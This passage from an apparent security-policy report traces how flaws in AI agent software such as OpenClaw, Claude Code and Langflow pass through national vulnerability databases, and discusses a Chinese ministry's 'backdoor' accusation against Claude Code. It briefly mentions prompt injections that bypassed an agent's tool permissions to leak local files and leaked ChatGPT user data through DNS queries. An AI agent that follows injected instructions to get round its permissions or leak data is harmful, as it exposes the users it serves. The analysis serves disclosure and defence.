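
One of the flaws was in QClaw, one of a set of OpenClaw products that Tencent launched in March. As the maker of a product on the Chinese market, Tencent would have had to report the flaw to MIIT within two days of learning of it. The flaw could therefore have reached all three national databases: CNNVD and CNVD through Qihoo 360, and NVDB through Tencent. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out servers for OpenClaw in February, so several large Chinese companies had a commercial reason to examine its code.

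Only one of the 23 entries is labelled as prompt injection. Most of the others are familiar software faults, such as weak login checks and unsafe handling of files. But the labels probably understate the role of prompt injection. CnTechPost described the flaw that Qihoo 360 announced on 30 March as a prompt injection that bypassed the agent's tool permissions and leaked local files. All four OpenClaw entries on the May list have other labels, so the company probably filed the flaw by its effect, as an information leak.

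OpenClaw's flaws also spread to products built on it. The institute found a business product that still contained an OpenClaw login flaw because its maker had not updated to the fixed version. Users of such a product remain unprotected until its maker tests and repackages the new OpenClaw release, and a scanner that looks for OpenClaw by name may miss the copy inside. Some products written from scratch repeated the same mistakes because their developers had copied OpenClaw's design. A government or a criminal group can therefore keep using a published OpenClaw flaw long after the project has fixed it.

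By 11 May, OpenClaw's developers had published more than 535 advisories, about twice as many as when Ristig and Hill counted them. In early 2026 the developers published more than four a day on average.

### Tracing one Anthropic flaw

Anthropic's products have had fewer public flaws, and it is easier to trace one from start to finish. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22561* (2026) records that Kazuma Matsumoto, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Cybersecurity by IERAE, found a flaw in the installer for the Claude desktop app on Windows. The installer loaded helper files from its own folder after Windows had given it administrator rights, so any malicious file an attacker had placed there would run with the same rights. This was an ordinary programming fault unrelated to the language model.

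The CNNVD entry, which Vulners' *Claude Code 安全漏洞* (2026) reproduces, calls it a flaw in Claude Code. The desktop app includes a graphical version of Claude Code, according to Secualive's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026), and this may explain the label. But the label could mislead a Chinese administrator, because the entry lists the affected versions as those before 1.1.3363, which is a desktop app version. Claude Code itself had already reached version 2.1, so an administrator who compared the numbers would conclude that the flaw had been fixed long ago.

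The flaw moved through the public databases quickly:

| Time (UTC) in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | HackerOne, the bug bounty company, reserves the CVE number |
| 31 March, 15:30 | The CVE record appears |
| 31 March, 16:16 | The NVD copies it |
| 31 March, 16:27 | CISA assesses the flaw and records no known exploitation |
| 31 March, 18:31 | The European Vulnerability Database adds an entry |
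| 31 March, no time given | CNNVD and Spain's INCIBE date their entries |
| 6 April | NVD analysts add the affected product, a weakness type and a severity score |

GCVE's *CVE-2026-22561* (2026) includes the NVD's version of the record, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22561* (2026) gives the Spanish date. As with EchoLeak, the shared date shows only when the databases listed the flaw, not whether the American, European and Chinese governments learned of it at the same time. If HackerOne reserved the number for this flaw and not as part of a batch, at least Matsumoto or HackerOne had known of it for 83 days by then, and presumably Anthropic had too. The public entries would look the same whether or not a government had also known.

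The CVE record lists the first safe version but not its release date, so it is also unclear how long the flaw was a zero-day. Anthropic may have fixed the installer in January or only just before publication.

CNNVD dates its entry 31 March, but the CVE record appeared at 15:30 UTC that day, which was 23:30 in Beijing. To publish on 31 March local time, CNNVD's staff would have had to write the entry within half an hour, or before the CVE record existed. More likely they copied the date along with the facts, since their description closely follows the CVE text. Such dates may therefore not show which country learned of a flaw first, because one database may have copied its date from the other.

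The flaw seems to be missing from Japan's databases, since none of the related entries listed on Vulners is from JVN or JVN iPedia. Yet a researcher at a Japanese security firm found it. He evidently reported it through HackerOne, an American company, and had no duty to tell IPA, so the Japanese government may have had no early access to it.

JVN iPedia does list other flaws in Anthropic's software, but it added them after a delay. Secualive's *Anthropic PBCのClaude SDK for TypeScript (anthropic-ai/sdk)における複数の脆弱性* (2026) copies an entry for a flaw in a toolkit for programmers. That flaw also became public on 31 March, and JVN iPedia added it on 21 April. It took seven days to add a Claude Code flaw that affected shared Windows computers, according to Secualive's *Anthropic PBCのClaude Codeにおける信頼できない検索パスに関する脆弱性* (2026), and 25 days to add a command injection flaw, according to the dates in Secualive's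 *Anthropic PBCのClaude Agent SDK等の複数製品におけるOS コマンドインジェクションの脆弱性* (2026). Some delay is expected because JVN iPedia translates much of its material from the NVD.

### A small sample of agent records

A sample of seven records, five on OpenClaw and two on Anthropic's software, gives a rough idea of how US agencies handle flaws in agents. Two of the records have already been described. The other five are GCVE's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), GCVE's *CVE-2026-41334* (2026), GCVE's *CVE-2026-41345* (2026), GCVE's *CVE-2026-41375* (2026) and Secualive's *CVE-2026-41686* (2026).

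| CVE number | Product | Fixed in version | CVE record published | CISA assessment | NVD product list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-25253 | OpenClaw | 2026.1.29 | 1 February | 3 February | Not confirmed |
| 2026-28472 | OpenClaw | 2026.2.2 | 5 March | 9 March | Not confirmed |
| 2026-41334 | OpenClaw | 2026.3.31 | 23 April | 24 April | Not confirmed |
| 2026-41345 | OpenClaw | 2026.3.31 | 23 April | 24 April | Not confirmed |
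| 2026-41375 | OpenClaw | 2026.3.28 | 28 April | 29 April | Not confirmed |
| 2026-22561 | Claude desktop app | 1.1.3363 | 31 March | 31 March | 6 April |
| 2026-41686 | Anthropic's TypeScript toolkit | 0.91.1 | 5 May | Not confirmed | By 13 May |

The NVD had product lists for both Anthropic flaws within about a week. NIST enriched the second even though it scored only 4.4 out of 10 and appeared three weeks after NIST had stopped trying to enrich every record. NIST may have done so because a federal agency uses the toolkit or because someone asked, but two records are too few to show how it treats agents in general.

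The OpenClaw rows do not answer the main question about the NVD. CISA assessed all five flaws within four days, recording whether anyone was exploiting them and how much control an attacker would gain. But it no longer writes the product lists that scanners need. For the January flaw, GCVE marks the product identifier as "guessed", which suggests the CVE record did not include one.

Enrichment can also introduce errors. OpenCVE, a tracking service that uses AI to annotate records, first gave the installer flaw a weakness type meant for programs that log too much data, according to the change history in its *CVE-2026-22561* (2026). The NVD's analysts supplied the right type five days later, and OpenCVE then removed its own. The NVD scored the flaw 7.8, while HackerOne had scored it 4.7 on a newer version of the scale.

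### Fixes before advisories

For OpenClaw, the longest delays in the sample came before CISA or the NVD had a CVE record to work on. If the version numbers are release dates, the CVE records for four of the five flaws appeared 23 to 31 days after the fix. VulnCheck, an outside threat intelligence company, assigned the CVE numbers for the three April records, so it was evidently helping to clear the backlog that Ristig and Hill had described.

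During those weeks, attackers could work out the flaws from the public fixes. Some users had a warning because OpenClaw's developers sometimes published an advisory on GitHub much sooner, as they did within about three days for the gateway's connection flaw. But an organisation that relied on CVE numbers would have learned of the flaw last.

Claude Code normally updates itself, so Anthropic can fix many copies before it tells anyone about a flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) reproduces an advisory from early February 2026 about a flaw that let the agent write files outside its permitted folder without asking. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory came out, much as they would have with a hosted agent. People who updated by hand learned of the flaw at the same time as any attacker.

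A fix without an advisory is harder to document, because the best evidence for it is that none was published. One possible case is a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI patched around March 2026. It could leak users' data through prompt injection and DNS queries, the requests that computers send to look up internet addresses. OECD's *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public list of AI incidents, mentions the patch but no advisory. This is weak evidence of a silent fix, since a short summary could leave an advisory out. But a silent fix is plausible because OpenAI's policy is generally not to reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers.

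### Langflow and the first 20 hours

Publishing a flaw promptly can also leave defenders too little time. In March 2026, a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications and agents on top of language models, let outsiders run their own code on the machines where it was installed. Attackers were using the flaw to gain access and steal data within 20 hours of its disclosure, according to the OECD's *Critical AI System Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and Langflow Lead to Security Risks*. This entry is also an AI-generated summary, so the 20-hour figure may not be exact, but it fits Healey's point that attacks now begin within hours.

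At that speed, most of the public databases are too slow to help. The NVD took six days to add a product list for the Claude installer, and JVN iPedia took between one and four weeks to list other Anthropic flaws. Even CISA's assessments of OpenClaw flaws mostly came the next day. A Langflow operator was safe only if the machine was not reachable from the internet or if someone acted on the advisory the same day.

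The attackers did not need early access. For most of a day after the advisory came out, few owners had updated, so anyone who could turn it into an exploit had time to use it. Intelligence services can use that period as easily as criminals can.

### The "backdoor" in Claude Code

In July 2026, MIIT used NVDB to publicly accuse an American company. Its notice warned that Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between April and June, contained "security backdoor vulnerabilities" and told people to uninstall or update them. According to the notice, a built-in monitoring mechanism could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent.

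Anthropic did not deny that the mechanism existed, but it rejected the claim that it had built spyware or a backdoor for espionage. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, wrote on X that the mechanism was an experiment to stop unauthorized resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, training one model on another's output. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* reports that he said the next day's release should remove it completely.

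*China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) reports that Alibaba engineers had taken Claude Code apart and found that it checked for Chinese time zones, proxy servers and the networks of AI laboratories. Tom's Hardware instead credits an individual developer with the discovery. Alibaba banned Claude Code internally before the notice appeared. According to Tom's Hardware, Shihipar's experiment began in June, but the versions in the notice go back to April. Anthropic may have shipped the code before switching it on, or one of the dates may be wrong.

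The two descriptions of the mechanism are largely compatible. Software can look for resellers and also collect information about its users without telling them, and MIIT had a fair complaint about consent. The word "backdoor" is harder to justify, because it normally means a hidden way into a system, and the reported checks sent information out. Neither account suggests that Anthropic could use the mechanism to run commands or read files on a user's computer. A time zone and a proxy address also reveal much less than "location and identity" implies, although Anthropic could presumably link them to an account.

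This was probably not a vulnerability in the usual sense. Anthropic had put the mechanism there on purpose, and no outsider was known to have exploited it. Calling it a vulnerability means treating the maker as the attacker, which governments sometimes have good reason to do. The NVD and eventually CNNVD listed the Adups phone software, which sent users' data to China, as a flaw. CNNVD took 236 days to do so, while NVDB warned about Claude Code within weeks of the last affected release. The databases are different and the cases are years apart, but Chinese officials clearly had less reason to hesitate over an American company.

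The timing also made the warning look political. In late June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distilling Claude on a large scale and called on the US government to intervene. It had earlier accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for the same purpose. The notice let MIIT respond by raising a public safety concern. It also gave update advice for a product that had never gone through the official review China requires for AI models. Many Chinese developers used the product through proxies and resellers, even though they were not supposed to have it.

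The warning still had some defensive value, because the developers did have the software and updating it would remove the mechanism. Readers expect technical findings from a vulnerability database, so an accusation published there carries more authority than one from a ministry spokesman. NVDB could easily lose that authority if users come to see its notices as moves in a dispute between companies, and they might then also ignore the sound advice on OpenClaw that it gave in February and March.
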